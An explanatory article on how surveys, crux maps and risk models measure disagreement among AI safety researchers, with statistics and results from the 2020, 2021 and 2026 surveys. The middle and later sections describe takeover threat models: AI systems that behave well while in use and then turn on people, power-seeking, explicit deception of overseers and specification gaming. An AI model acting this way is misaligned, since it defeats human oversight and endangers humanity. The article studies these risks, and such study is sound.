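# How surveys, crux maps and risk models measure disagreement among AI alignment researchers

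## What does it mean to measure disagreement among alignment researchers?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. An alignment researcher might study why a model learns to flatter the people who rate its answers, or look for ways to supervise a system whose work no human can check. Safety researchers are a wider group that also includes people working on AI governance and strategy. The field has no register of members, so anyone who studies it has to decide who belongs. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues found the 21 experts for *Conditional Trees* (2024) through recommendations from funders and contacts. Thirteen had academic or professional experience directly in AI risk, and most of the others came from neighbouring fields such as machine learning.

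Alignment researchers disagree about how likely advanced AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They also disagree about how such a catastrophe would happen. Some worry mainly about an AI system escaping human control, while others worry more about a small group using obedient AI to seize power. Researchers who fear the same thing can still want different remedies, such as more technical research or governments stopping companies from building the most capable systems.

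A funder with a fixed budget must choose between research agendas whose champions contradict each other, and a newcomer must choose a problem to work on. A minister who hears one expert put the risk at 1% and another at 50% needs to know whether both are outliers and what evidence would bring them closer. McCaslin and colleagues argue that policymakers need forecasts that are accurate and address the right questions, and experts can help identify the near-term events that bear most on the long-term risk. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) points out that diagnosing a dispute can help members of the public who haven't formed a view, even if the people in it never agree.

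### Surveys, maps and models

A survey measures disagreement by asking many people the same question, such as "How likely is an existential catastrophe from AI before 2100?", and reporting where the answers lie and how far apart they are. Surveys can easily reach a large group, but they miss disagreement about reasons when they ask only for a number, since two people who both answer 20% may have little else in common.

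A hypothesis map is a diagram that shows which claims the answers depend on, with arrows from each disputed claim to the claims it supports. The field's first such map appeared in 2019. A reader can start at a conclusion such as "misaligned AI will take over" and follow the arrows backwards to find where two researchers disagree. The map has no numbers, so it doesn't show how much each disagreement matters.

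A risk model calculates the probability of a conclusion from the probabilities people assign to those claims. Suppose that catastrophe requires three things: developers build very powerful AI, that AI has goals its developers did not intend, and people fail to correct it in time. Ana assigns these 80%, 40% and 25%, each assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplying them gives 8%. Ben assigns 80%, 50% and 80%, which gives 32%. If Ana adopts Ben's number for unintended goals, her total rises only to 10%, but if she adopts his number for failed correction, it rises to about 26%. Most of their disagreement is therefore about whether people will correct the AI in time. Larger models are often Bayesian networks, graphs in which each claim has probabilities conditional on the claims that feed into it. The result also depends on which steps the model includes, so a researcher who thinks these three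 leave out the main danger will reject the calculation whatever numbers are used.

### The statistics of spread and agreement

Surveys of AI risk often ask for a credence, the probability that a person assigns to a claim. A credence of 10% in an AI-caused existential catastrophe is a degree of belief, since there is no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. People in the field informally call a person's credence in such a catastrophe their "P(doom)".

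The median of a group's credences is the middle one when they are sorted from lowest to highest, or the point halfway between the two middle ones if the number of people is even. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people. The interquartile range covers the middle half of the sorted list, and the standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of an answer from the mean (the square root of the average squared distance). Percentage agreement is the share of people who give a particular answer, or an answer within a range the researcher has chosen.

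Take three invented groups of ten people, each with a median of 10%.

| | Clustered | Evenly spread | Two camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credences (%) | 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17, 19 | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 15, 15, 15, 15, 16 |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Interquartile range | 9–11% | 5–15% | 5–15% |
| Standard deviation (points) | 1.1 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
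| People within 2 points of the median | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Share who accept "at least 10%" | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Share who accept "at least 5%" | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Bimodality coefficient | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.97 |

The median and the mean don't help distinguish the three groups, and in the group with two camps nobody holds the view they describe. The interquartile range separates the clustered group from the other two but is identical for those two. The standard deviation is worse because it is slightly smaller for the two camps than for the even spread, so a reader who used it to measure division would rank those groups in the wrong order.

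Two camps differ from an even spread in having an empty middle, which is easiest to see by plotting the answers or counting the people near the median. The bimodality coefficient summarizes the same information in one number. In its simple form, it is the squared skewness (a measure of lopsidedness) plus one, divided by the kurtosis. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distances from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it reaches its minimum of 1 when everyone is the same distance from the mean. All three groups are symmetric, so their skewness is zero and the coefficient is one over the kurtosis. It is near 1 for two equal camps and near 0.56 for an even spread. A plot is safer, though, because a single cluster with a long tail on one side can also have a high coefficient.

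The mean and the median differ when the answers are lopsided. If the person in the clustered group who answered 12% had answered 90%, the mean would have risen from 10% to 17.8%, but the median and the interquartile range would not have changed. So a group's headline figure can depend on which average the researcher picks.

Percentage agreement needs the most care because the result depends on the thresholds the researcher chooses. It is widely used in Delphi studies, where experts answer a survey over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* reviewed 287 such studies and found that 81% defined consensus as percentage agreement, generally with a cut-off of 70%, 75% or 80%. With the 80% cut-off, all three invented groups, including the two camps, reach consensus on the statement "the risk is at least 5%",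 but none does if the statement is changed to "at least 10%".

When answers are worded, some researchers count each point on the scale separately and others merge neighbouring points. If 40% of a panel agree with a statement and 35% strongly agree, a researcher who merges the two can report 75% agreement, while one who keeps them separate can report no consensus. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* distinguishes two senses of "consensus": agreement with the statement and agreement among the participants. A panel that unanimously rejects a proposal has reached consensus only in the second sense. Researchers usually report the median for these scales, because the step from "neutral" to "agree" need not equal the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Many also treat an interquartile range of one point or less on a five-point scale as a sign of consensus, but *Q sample construction*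 traces that rule to sources that used a different measure of spread, and concludes that no criterion is universally accepted.

The word "polarized" is just as ambiguous. In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues distinguish nine phenomena the word could refer to and suggest measures for each. Someone who calls alignment researchers polarized could mean that their answers cover a wide range or that their answers form two clusters. The invented groups show that either can occur without the other.

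### One person's uncertainty and many people's disagreement

Disagreement is the spread of answers across people, which is separate from how unsure each person is. Ten researchers who all put the risk of catastrophe at 50% agree perfectly, though each is as uncertain as possible about a yes-or-no question. If five are instead sure of catastrophe and five are sure of safety, the average is still 50%, but nobody is uncertain and the group disagrees as much as possible.

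The difference is easier to see in questions about dates, because each person can have a distribution of possible years. If a researcher pools the distributions of everyone on a panel into one, the variance of the pool (the standard deviation squared) is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. The economists Zarnowitz and Lambros gave this decomposition in 1987, and *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) applies it to inflation forecasts.

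Two panels' pooled forecasts can have the same mean and variance even if the members of only one panel disagree with each other. Suppose every member of the first panel expects human-level AI around 2040, with a standard deviation of ten years. The individual variance is 100 and the disagreement is zero, so the pooled variance is 100. On the second panel, half the members centre their forecasts on 2032 and half on 2048, each with a standard deviation of six years. The pooled mean is again 2040 and the pooled variance is again 100, but now 36 comes from individual uncertainty and 64 from disagreement.

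Most surveys of timelines ask each person for the year by which they think the event is 50% likely. The spread of those years measures disagreement between people, not how uncertain each person is. People easily confuse the two. In the comments on a 2026 survey of people at a summit of AI safety leaders, one reader argued that the survey understated the variance in views about timelines, and cited the wide range of dates that individual forecasters consider possible. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that one person's beliefs and many people's medians are different kinds of distribution. The survey might still have missed part of the field, but one forecaster's uncertainty is not evidence that it did.

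Low disagreement is also not reliable evidence of knowledge. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes how forecasters with out-of-date information all fall back on the same long-run average, so their forecasts converge while each forecaster's uncertainty grows. *Agreed and Disagreed Uncertainty* (2023) reports a strong negative correlation between disagreement and uncertainty in economic survey data. Alignment researchers who have all read the same few essays could converge for a similar reason, and readers of a survey could not tell from a narrow interquartile range whether shared evidence or shared reading produced it.

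### Facts, values and words

Two people who agree about the world can still answer a survey question differently because they interpret its words differently. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst in the 1950s, found that members of his team had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report but meant anything from 20% to 80% by it (Sabien retells the story in *Double Crux*). Stating probabilities as numbers removes that ambiguity, but people can still interpret the event itself differently. Suppose two researchers both expect a 10% chance of human extinction and a further 30% chance that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Asked for their P(doom), one answers 10% and the other 40%, because only the second counts permanent loss of control as doom.

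Two researchers can agree on the probability of every outcome and still disagree about what to do, because their values differ. One may want to delay advanced AI by twenty years for the sake of future generations, while the other gives more weight to sick people alive now whom AI-discovered medicines might save.

Koçak and colleagues sort the premises of an argument more finely, into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs and evaluations, because different kinds of premise need different remedies. People can settle a question of current fact by collecting data, and a disagreement about causes by running a test for which the two beliefs predict different results. If they define a term differently, they can translate between the definitions. When their values differ, more information is unlikely to help, and they are left to negotiate or reach a partial settlement. A forecast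 about 2070 is hard to settle in any of these ways because the decisive data will arrive too late to be useful, which is a large part of why disputes about AI risk last so long.

### Cruxes

A crux is a claim that, if settled, would change a person's view on a larger question. Bensinger, Raemon and gjm add, in the LessWrong forum's entry on the term, that the change has to be large. Sabien gives the example of someone who favours school dress codes because they think dress codes reduce distraction and soften the divisions between rich and poor pupils. If good evidence shows that dress codes do neither, that person may well drop the policy, or discover a further reason they had not mentioned. Identifying these cruxes turns an argument about what schools should do into two questions that a researcher could study.

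The two sides must also differ on a question for it to be a crux of their disagreement. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) defines a crux as a sub-question that forecasts disagree on and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. Identifying one therefore requires more than one forecast. The paper's definition is for forecasts by language models, but it also applies to people.

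Suppose one alignment researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and another puts it at 40%. Both think that companies will build AI that outperforms people at most work. The pessimist's estimate would fall sharply without that belief, but the belief can't explain the gap between them because both hold it. They disagree about whether dangerous AI will first cause smaller, visible accidents that frighten developers into caution. The optimist's estimate would rise to 30% if she stopped expecting such accidents, and the pessimist's would fall to 10% if he started expecting them. The claim that these accidents will come first is therefore a crux for both researchers, which Sabien calls a double crux.

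Some questions are stronger cruxes than others, and McCaslin and colleagues measure this strength by what they call value of information, which is how far a person expects the answer to a question to move their view. There are several formulas for it, and the simplest to follow is the average size of the shift. For example, suppose someone has a credence of 10% in catastrophe. She thinks a certain warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing by 2030, and that her credence would rise to 30% if it did and fall to 5% if it did not. Her expected shift is 8 percentage points (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5). A far more alarming event would raise her credence to 90%, but she thinks it only 1% likely, so its expected shift is about 1.6 points and the warning sign is about five times as valuable to watch by this measure.

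Some disagreements have no major crux. A researcher's credence may rest on a dozen considerations, none of which would change it much alone, and the ones that matter most to her may matter little to her opponent. Even a long discussion may not turn up one claim that would bring them together. To locate their disagreement, someone has to write down all the claims and how they combine, which takes much more work than asking each researcher for a probability.

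## How far apart are safety researchers on the overall risk?

The newest figures come from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in AI safety and other existential risk work. In February 2026, before the summit, its organisers asked attendees how likely humans are to go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. Fifty-nine of them let the organisers publish their answers.

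The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Answers of 20–29% were the most common, but nine people (15%) said 70% or more, which helps explain why the mean is so far above the median.

One way to judge these gaps is by how much evidence would close them. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 14% thinks the odds are about six to one against it, while someone at 50% thinks they are even. By Bayes' rule, the first person would move to 50% after seeing evidence about six times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. A few informative experiments might supply that evidence, if both people agreed beforehand on what the results would mean. Moving from 5% to 95% would take evidence 361 times as likely, so the attendees at those two ends must understand the situation very differently.

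All 59 respondents put the risk at 5% or more. This agreement partly reflects who attended, since people who think the risk is negligible rarely go to a summit about it. Readers of the results also disputed how well the attendees represent even the people who do worry about the risk.

The question didn't mention AI, so the answers are not quite P(doom) figures. One respondent said most of their probability came from the indirect effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war. Respondents also had different ideas of what "disempowerment" covers. One put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and wasn't sure that outcome would be bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence, even with no humans like today's around.

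A researcher's risk estimate can be much higher for AI takeover than for human extinction. In the discussion of the results, Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He also said he mostly agreed with an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 9% chance of extinction from such a takeover.

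### Do shorter timelines explain the higher estimates?

People who expect very powerful AI soon have more reason to worry, because there is less time to make it safe. The organisers also asked attendees for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI (artificial general intelligence). They defined AGI as an AI system, or a collection of them, that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A role counts if machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers switch to them.

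The median year by which attendees thought AGI at least 50% likely was 2033, and the mean was 2034. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. Of the attendees, 22% thought AGI at least 50% likely by 2030, and 73% thought so by 2035. The 48 people who answered an optional question about the year by which AGI is 25% likely gave a median of 2030. Several attendees said they would have given earlier dates if the definition had left out physical work, and one put the difference at one to three years.

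Attendees who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timelines account for about 6% of the variance in risk estimates. With 59 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to 0.01, so there may be no relationship.

Timelines may still matter to the wider dispute. Half of the attendees chose dates within the same five years, and a correlation is usually weaker when one of the two quantities barely varies. A survey that included people who expect AGI in 2080 might find a stronger correlation. Within this group, though, two people who expect AGI in 2031 and 2036 would probably still disagree about the risk even if they agreed on a date.

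### The surveys of 2020 and 2021

Rob Bensinger ran the survey reported in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021) while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff are among the most pessimistic in the field. He sent it to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered. They worked at MIRI, OpenAI, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI or the funder Open Philanthropy, or had recently left OpenAI.

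Bensinger asked how likely it was that too little technical research on AI safety would make the future drastically less valuable than it might have been. The mean answer was about 30% and the median was 20%. Bensinger also asked how likely the same outcome was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted. The mean answer was about 40% and the median was 30%.

The second question is closer to an ordinary P(doom). The first compares the future we will get with one in which humanity makes an enormous research effort, so it measures how much of the danger research could remove. Bensinger suggested imagining ten thousand top researchers working on the problem for 200 years before AGI arrives.

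Researchers who agreed on one question could be far apart on the other. Four commenters gave 50% for AI systems not doing what their deployers wanted, but their answers for insufficient research were 10%, 15%, 20% and 50%. A fifth commenter, who answered 90% and 20% respectively, explained that technical research was necessary but that humanity also needed a major effort on many other things. Another gave the research question the higher number (10% against 5%), reasoning that a truly massive research programme could also fix failures of coordination between people.

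The answers varied at least as much as those at the summit. In the published comments alone, one person answered about 2% to both questions and another answered 98% and 96%. Many respondents warned that their numbers were unstable or might change if they spent longer on them, and one gave only ranges, 10–50% and 10–90%.

Answers differed widely by employer. On the second question, the mean answer was 80% among the five people who said they worked at MIRI and about 21% among OpenAI respondents. Among all respondents who named an organisation other than MIRI, the mean was 28% and the median 26%. Several people at the Future of Humanity Institute answered 10% or very close to it on both questions. These groups are tiny, and 17 of the 44 respondents named no employer, so the exact figures are unreliable. But a gap this large between MIRI and everyone else is hard to attribute to chance.

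The split between technical and strategy researchers is less clear. In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of the organisations would give more than 10% to a claim much like his first question. Only 11 of the 19 who fitted that description did so: 10 of the 15 technical researchers and one of the other four. Technical researchers may be more worried, but the other group is so small that one changed answer would have moved its share by 25 percentage points.

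### Why did two similar surveys get such different answers?

Nine months earlier, in August 2020, Clarke, ac and jonasschuett had surveyed 75 safety and governance researchers, mainly to learn which dangers respondents found most likely (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). They also asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. One of the three reported in a reply to Bensinger that the mean was 23% and the median 10%. For the next 50 years alone, the mean was 12% and the median 5%. When they asked respondents to assume that AI safety and governance received no further work or money from the communities most concerned with the long-term future, the median was 25%.

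These figures are puzzling because the 2020 median was a third of Bensinger's, even though the 2020 definition was broader. A broader event can't be less likely than a narrower one that it contains. Bensinger's second question covered only AI systems that fail to do what their deployers want. The 2020 definition also included people misusing AI, and futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. Clarke and colleagues told one reader that they had also meant to include a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented, though they conceded that respondents may not have read the definition that way.

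One possible explanation for the higher estimates in Bensinger's survey is that MIRI staff made up about 19% of the respondents who named an employer, compared with about 2% in the 2020 survey. But removing the five MIRI respondents lowers Bensinger's mean only from 40% to about 35%, still well above the 2020 mean of 23%. Keeping only people who named another employer lowers the mean to 28%, but their median of 26% is still more than double the 2020 median.

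The 2020 survey also left out OpenAI and DeepMind, which Bensinger's survey included, and went to eight groups that his did not, several of them small or less focused on AGI. Nobody in Bensinger's survey named DeepMind as their employer, and the OpenAI respondents gave low answers, so if leaving out those two laboratories changed the 2020 average, it should have raised it.

Wording and format may have contributed to the gap between the two surveys. Some people in 2020 may have read "existential catastrophe" as extinction despite the definition, while Bensinger's phrase "drastically less than it could have been" sounds like something that could easily happen. Bensinger let people write any number, but the 2020 respondents had to choose from a list that began at 0.0001% and had 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. Bensinger's survey may have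 raised estimates, because some of the people he asked had followed an online argument in which he defended high ones, and they knew who would read their answers.

Nobody tested these explanations separately, and two modest samples can differ partly by chance. The format seems to matter at least as much as the inclusion of MIRI's staff, since the medians still differ when those staff are excluded. But this is a judgement reached by elimination, and a proper test would give both formats to people from the same organisations.

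### Has the field become more worried since 2020?

| | Clarke and colleagues | Bensinger's second question | Summit survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2020 | May 2021 | February 2026 |
| Answers | 75 | 44 | 59 published |
| Event | Existential catastrophe | Future drastically worse than it could have been | Extinction or permanent disempowerment |
| Cause | AI, including misuse and poor use | AI not doing what its deployers wanted | Any |
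| Deadline | None | None | 2100 |
| Mean | 23% | 40% | 34% |
| Median | 10% | 30% | 25% |

The surveys can't show whether researchers' views of the overall risk have changed. The 2026 median is 15 points higher than the 2020 median but five points lower than the 2021 median. The median rose 20 points between the 2020 and 2021 surveys, and it's hard to believe that the field tripled its estimate of the risk in nine months. Changing the respondents and the question was apparently enough to move the median that far, so a smaller difference across six years isn't good evidence that anyone changed their mind.

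Adjusting for the deadlines doesn't make the surveys much easier to compare. The 2020 respondents' median halved when the question covered only the next 50 years, so a deadline of 2100 might have given a median between 5% and 10%, which makes the rise to 25% look larger. But the summit question included catastrophes unrelated to AI, and the organisers put it to people invited to a meeting on existential risk, whereas the 2020 survey went to researchers at a dozen organisations. To find a trend, someone would have to put one of the old questions, unchanged, to the same people or to a new sample drawn in the same way.

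Other recent surveys asked different questions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts to find out why people such as Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who puts the risk at about 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning who puts it near zero, are so far apart. Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked experts how likely each of several kinds of AI risk was to cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 on the current path. Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) charts the results, which run from 12.8% for false information to 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities. These figures aren't directly comparable with the summit's 25%, because a catastrophe can be far short of the end of humanity and these experts were considering only a few years.

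### Why public P(doom) figures are not a sample

Most people encounter this disagreement through lists of famous people's risk estimates. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, keeps one of the best-known lists. It includes company executives, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and a few eminent computer scientists, along with survey averages. These people are listed because they are well known and gave an estimate, and were not chosen to represent safety researchers.

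Such a list leaves out people who give no number, as events in September 2026 show. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported replies from two senior colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising AI systems whose output people struggle to check, also agreed but gave no number. *The AI Apocalypse?* (Zeteo, 2026), which collected such posts, reported that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the pace of progress terrifying but didn't know his probability of literal extinction. Only Hubinger could be listed, though Marks and Wolfe may be just as worried.

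Hubinger's figure is also hard to compare with anyone else's. "More than 10%" could mean 11% or 60%. He was talking about the death of every human within ten years, a much narrower event than the one in the summit survey. The Financial Express article *'AI could kill all humans'* points out that he was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic. The deadline also changed as the story spread. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives it as "this decade", which cuts about six years from the period he had in mind.

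The people who replied to Coxon were also self-selected, and staff who thought he was exaggerating had less reason to reply. Marks added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. That may be true, but checking it would require a survey of the staff.

Some of the most pessimistic researchers dislike giving a number. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he thinks human extinction is the most likely outcome. Yet *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects to assigning a P(doom). But Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, gives an estimate of 10–20%. Scribner quotes it alongside his remark that anyone who offers such a probability is "really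 just making a wild guess".

It is unclear whether public estimates of the risk are higher or lower than what people privately believe. Critics of the AI companies suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful, while Coxon says that executives tone down their fears for the press. In 2021 Bensinger suspected that public estimates were too low, because a researcher who names a high number risks sounding like a crank. A reader who kept a database of about 15 earlier estimates, most of them public, found that the figure from Bensinger's anonymous survey was roughly the fourth highest, as his explanation would predict. But three earlier anonymous surveys, including the 2020 one, had all produced lower figures than Bensinger's.

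## Which dangers do they think most likely?

Two researchers who give the same number for the overall risk may be picturing different events. Clarke and colleagues' 2020 survey described five risk scenarios, also called threat models, and added a sixth option for anything else. Of the 135 people they contacted, 75 responded.

Three of the scenarios end with AI systems in control. In "Superintelligence", named after a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world. The other two come from *What failure looks like*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In one of these, the influence-seeking scenario, developers accidentally train many AI systems to want influence. The systems behave well while that keeps them in use, then turn on people once they are capable enough, and humanity dies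 out or loses all control over its future.

In Christiano's other scenario, which has no such moment, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a 2021 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a robot police officer programmed to reduce the crime rate, which might make crimes hard to report. As systems like this take over more of society, people permanently lose some of their influence over the future, even though the official figures look excellent.

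In the remaining two scenarios, people cause the harm. War covers conflicts between humans that become existential catastrophes only because of developments in AI. For example, a country might attack a rival before the rival's military AI gives it an unbeatable lead. Misuse covers other deliberate harm, such as terrorists using AI to invent a superweapon or a dictatorship using it to make its rule permanent.

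### The same averages can hide opposite rankings

Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then to say how likely it was that each scenario had been the cause. This measures the relative likelihood of the scenarios separately from the overall risk. Suppose one researcher puts the overall risk at 2% and another at 50%, and both think war would be the cause 30% of the time. They would give the same answer about war, though their overall probabilities of an AI-related war destroying humanity's future are 0.6% and 15%.

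The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The means were 15–18% for the five scenarios and 25% for "other". Averages this close can come from people who agree on almost nothing, so they don't show that individual researchers find these dangers about equally likely. For example, here are three invented researchers' answers to a shorter version of the question.

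| | AI takeover | Misuse | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Dev | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Erin | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Mean | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Carla and Dev rank the dangers in opposite orders, and Erin thinks a different danger is most likely than either of them does. None of the three thinks the dangers are equally likely, but the medians are identical across the dangers, and so are the means. The medians add up to only 60%, which is a clue that the three disagree, because the total would be 100% if they had all given the same answers. In the real survey, the six medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%.

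The spread of the real answers is better evidence. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%, and for some of the other options it spanned as many as 31 points. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Nobody can give 70% to two scenarios, so at least five respondents each had a different clear favourite.

Clarke and colleagues also measured how far answers were from the mean, on average. The distance was 13 percentage points for "Superintelligence" and ranged from 9 to 18 points across all the options. For comparison, they calculated that an extreme split, with six equal camps each certain of a different option, would produce a distance of about 28 points. The observed distances were roughly one-third to two-thirds of that.

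They also report that 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less, and that 64% did so for at least three. These figures are weaker evidence of disagreement than they seem, because the probabilities of the six options have to add up to 100%, and respondents who all agreed that the same three dangers were unlikely would produce similar figures.

Respondents' jobs explain little of the disagreement. People working in policy gave somewhat more weight to war and misuse, while technical researchers gave more to AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* puts the difference at around 10% versus 15%, based on graphs that were hard to read. The correlations between scenarios were also weak, so you couldn't predict much about someone's other worries from their worry about war.

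The respondents were also unsure of their answers, even though they had been instructed to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

### How much depends on the list of options?

The large share for "other" suggests that the list was missing something. Some respondents described their scenarios, most of which had no public write-up. A few were variations on the three takeover scenarios, so part of the 20% may reflect disagreement about the boundaries between scenarios. Clarke and colleagues conceded that the scenarios could overlap. For example, a war in which AI weapons escape everyone's control could reasonably go under more than one heading.

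How Clarke and colleagues divided the dangers also affects which one seems most likely. The median respondent gave the three takeover scenarios a combined 50%. If the survey had offered "AI takeover" as a single option, that option would have come far ahead of war and misuse, and readers would probably remember the survey as showing that safety researchers have one main fear. Respondents mostly agreed that takeover was a leading danger but disagreed about what form it would take.

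By 2020, researchers seem to have thought the classic scenario of one system suddenly taking over was less likely than they once had. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents said they gave "Superintelligence" a lower probability than in their first year in the field. But they were recalling their earlier views, and Clarke and colleagues point out that they may find the scenario itself just as plausible as before and now expect some other catastrophe to happen first.

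### DeepMind's attempt at a shared scenario

Treating the takeover scenarios as one danger makes more sense if they share an underlying cause. In 2022 members of DeepMind's AGI safety team reviewed the published threat models to see how much they had in common. The review is part of *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022), a collection by team member Victoria Krakovna (username Vika).

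The team sorted the threat models by technical cause and by the path from that cause to catastrophe. One cause is specification gaming, in which developers reward the wrong behaviour during training and the system learns it. The other is goal misgeneralization, in which the system behaves well in training but competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. In one path, a misaligned system seeks power because power helps with almost any goal. In the other, catastrophe results from complicated interactions between many AI systems that society relies on and can't easily switch off.

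Five of the threat models combined both technical causes with power-seeking, as did the scenario the team itself agreed on. The team concluded that alignment researchers may agree more about the source of the danger than their arguments suggest. The researchers still disagreed about how hard the problem is and what would count as solving it.

This agreement covers only catastrophes from *misaligned* AI, because the team assumed one had occurred and asked how it would most likely have happened. The team left out threat models in which the main problem is people's poor decisions about using AI, which excluded war and misuse. By October 2024, a DeepMind safety lead was using a broader list in the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, with four categories of threat that included misuse and systemic risks.

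One reader didn't share even this narrow agreement. He objected that the team's story had unnecessary steps, because training a system on human approval already rewards it for deceiving people, whether or not it plans to seize power. He thought Christiano's scenario of easy-to-measure goals was the more natural default. A member of the team replied that a misalignment catastrophe was perhaps 20 times more likely to involve explicit deception than not. The two still disagreed about how a takeover would happen, as the respondents had in 2020.

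The evidence for the shared scenario is also uneven. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna called the evidence for specification gaming strong, citing more than 70 examples. She thought the evidence for goal misgeneralization was weaker and the evidence for power-seeking quite uncertain. Power-seeking is the step that turns a badly trained system into a catastrophe, so the team's agreement about it had to depend more on argument than on observation.

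### The Delphi study of 2026

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the study that Scribner charted, surveyed a much broader group about a much longer list of dangers. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries. Each needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial research contributions on AI risk and governance to qualify. The organisers recruited them through their own database, nominations from participants, professional networks and a public form where people could put themselves forward. Of the 826 people approached through the database and nominations, 163 (20%) took part.

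The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw the group's ratings and one another's anonymous reasons, and 214 people completed all three rounds.

The study covered 24 risks, from toxic content and fraud to environmental harm and AI systems pursuing their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur within five years. "Substantial" harm included 1–99 deaths, "severe" harm went up to a million, and "catastrophic" harm meant more than a million. A financial loss above $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy also counted as catastrophic.

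They did this once for business as usual and once for a future in which governments and organisations take pragmatic, cost-effective steps to reduce the risks. These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
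| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The differences in mean severity are tiny and the intervals overlap, so the order within the table means little. The categories overlap too. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could count as a dangerous capability or as a weapon. Competition between developers is mainly a reason other disasters might happen, rather than a disaster in itself.

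The danger closest to alignment researchers' central concern, AI systems pursuing their own goals, is missing from the table. The experts gave it about a 17% chance of causing catastrophic harm, higher than their figure for false information, but it ranked lower because mean severity counts every level of harm. A danger that will almost certainly do moderate damage can outrank one that will probably do little but might kill millions.

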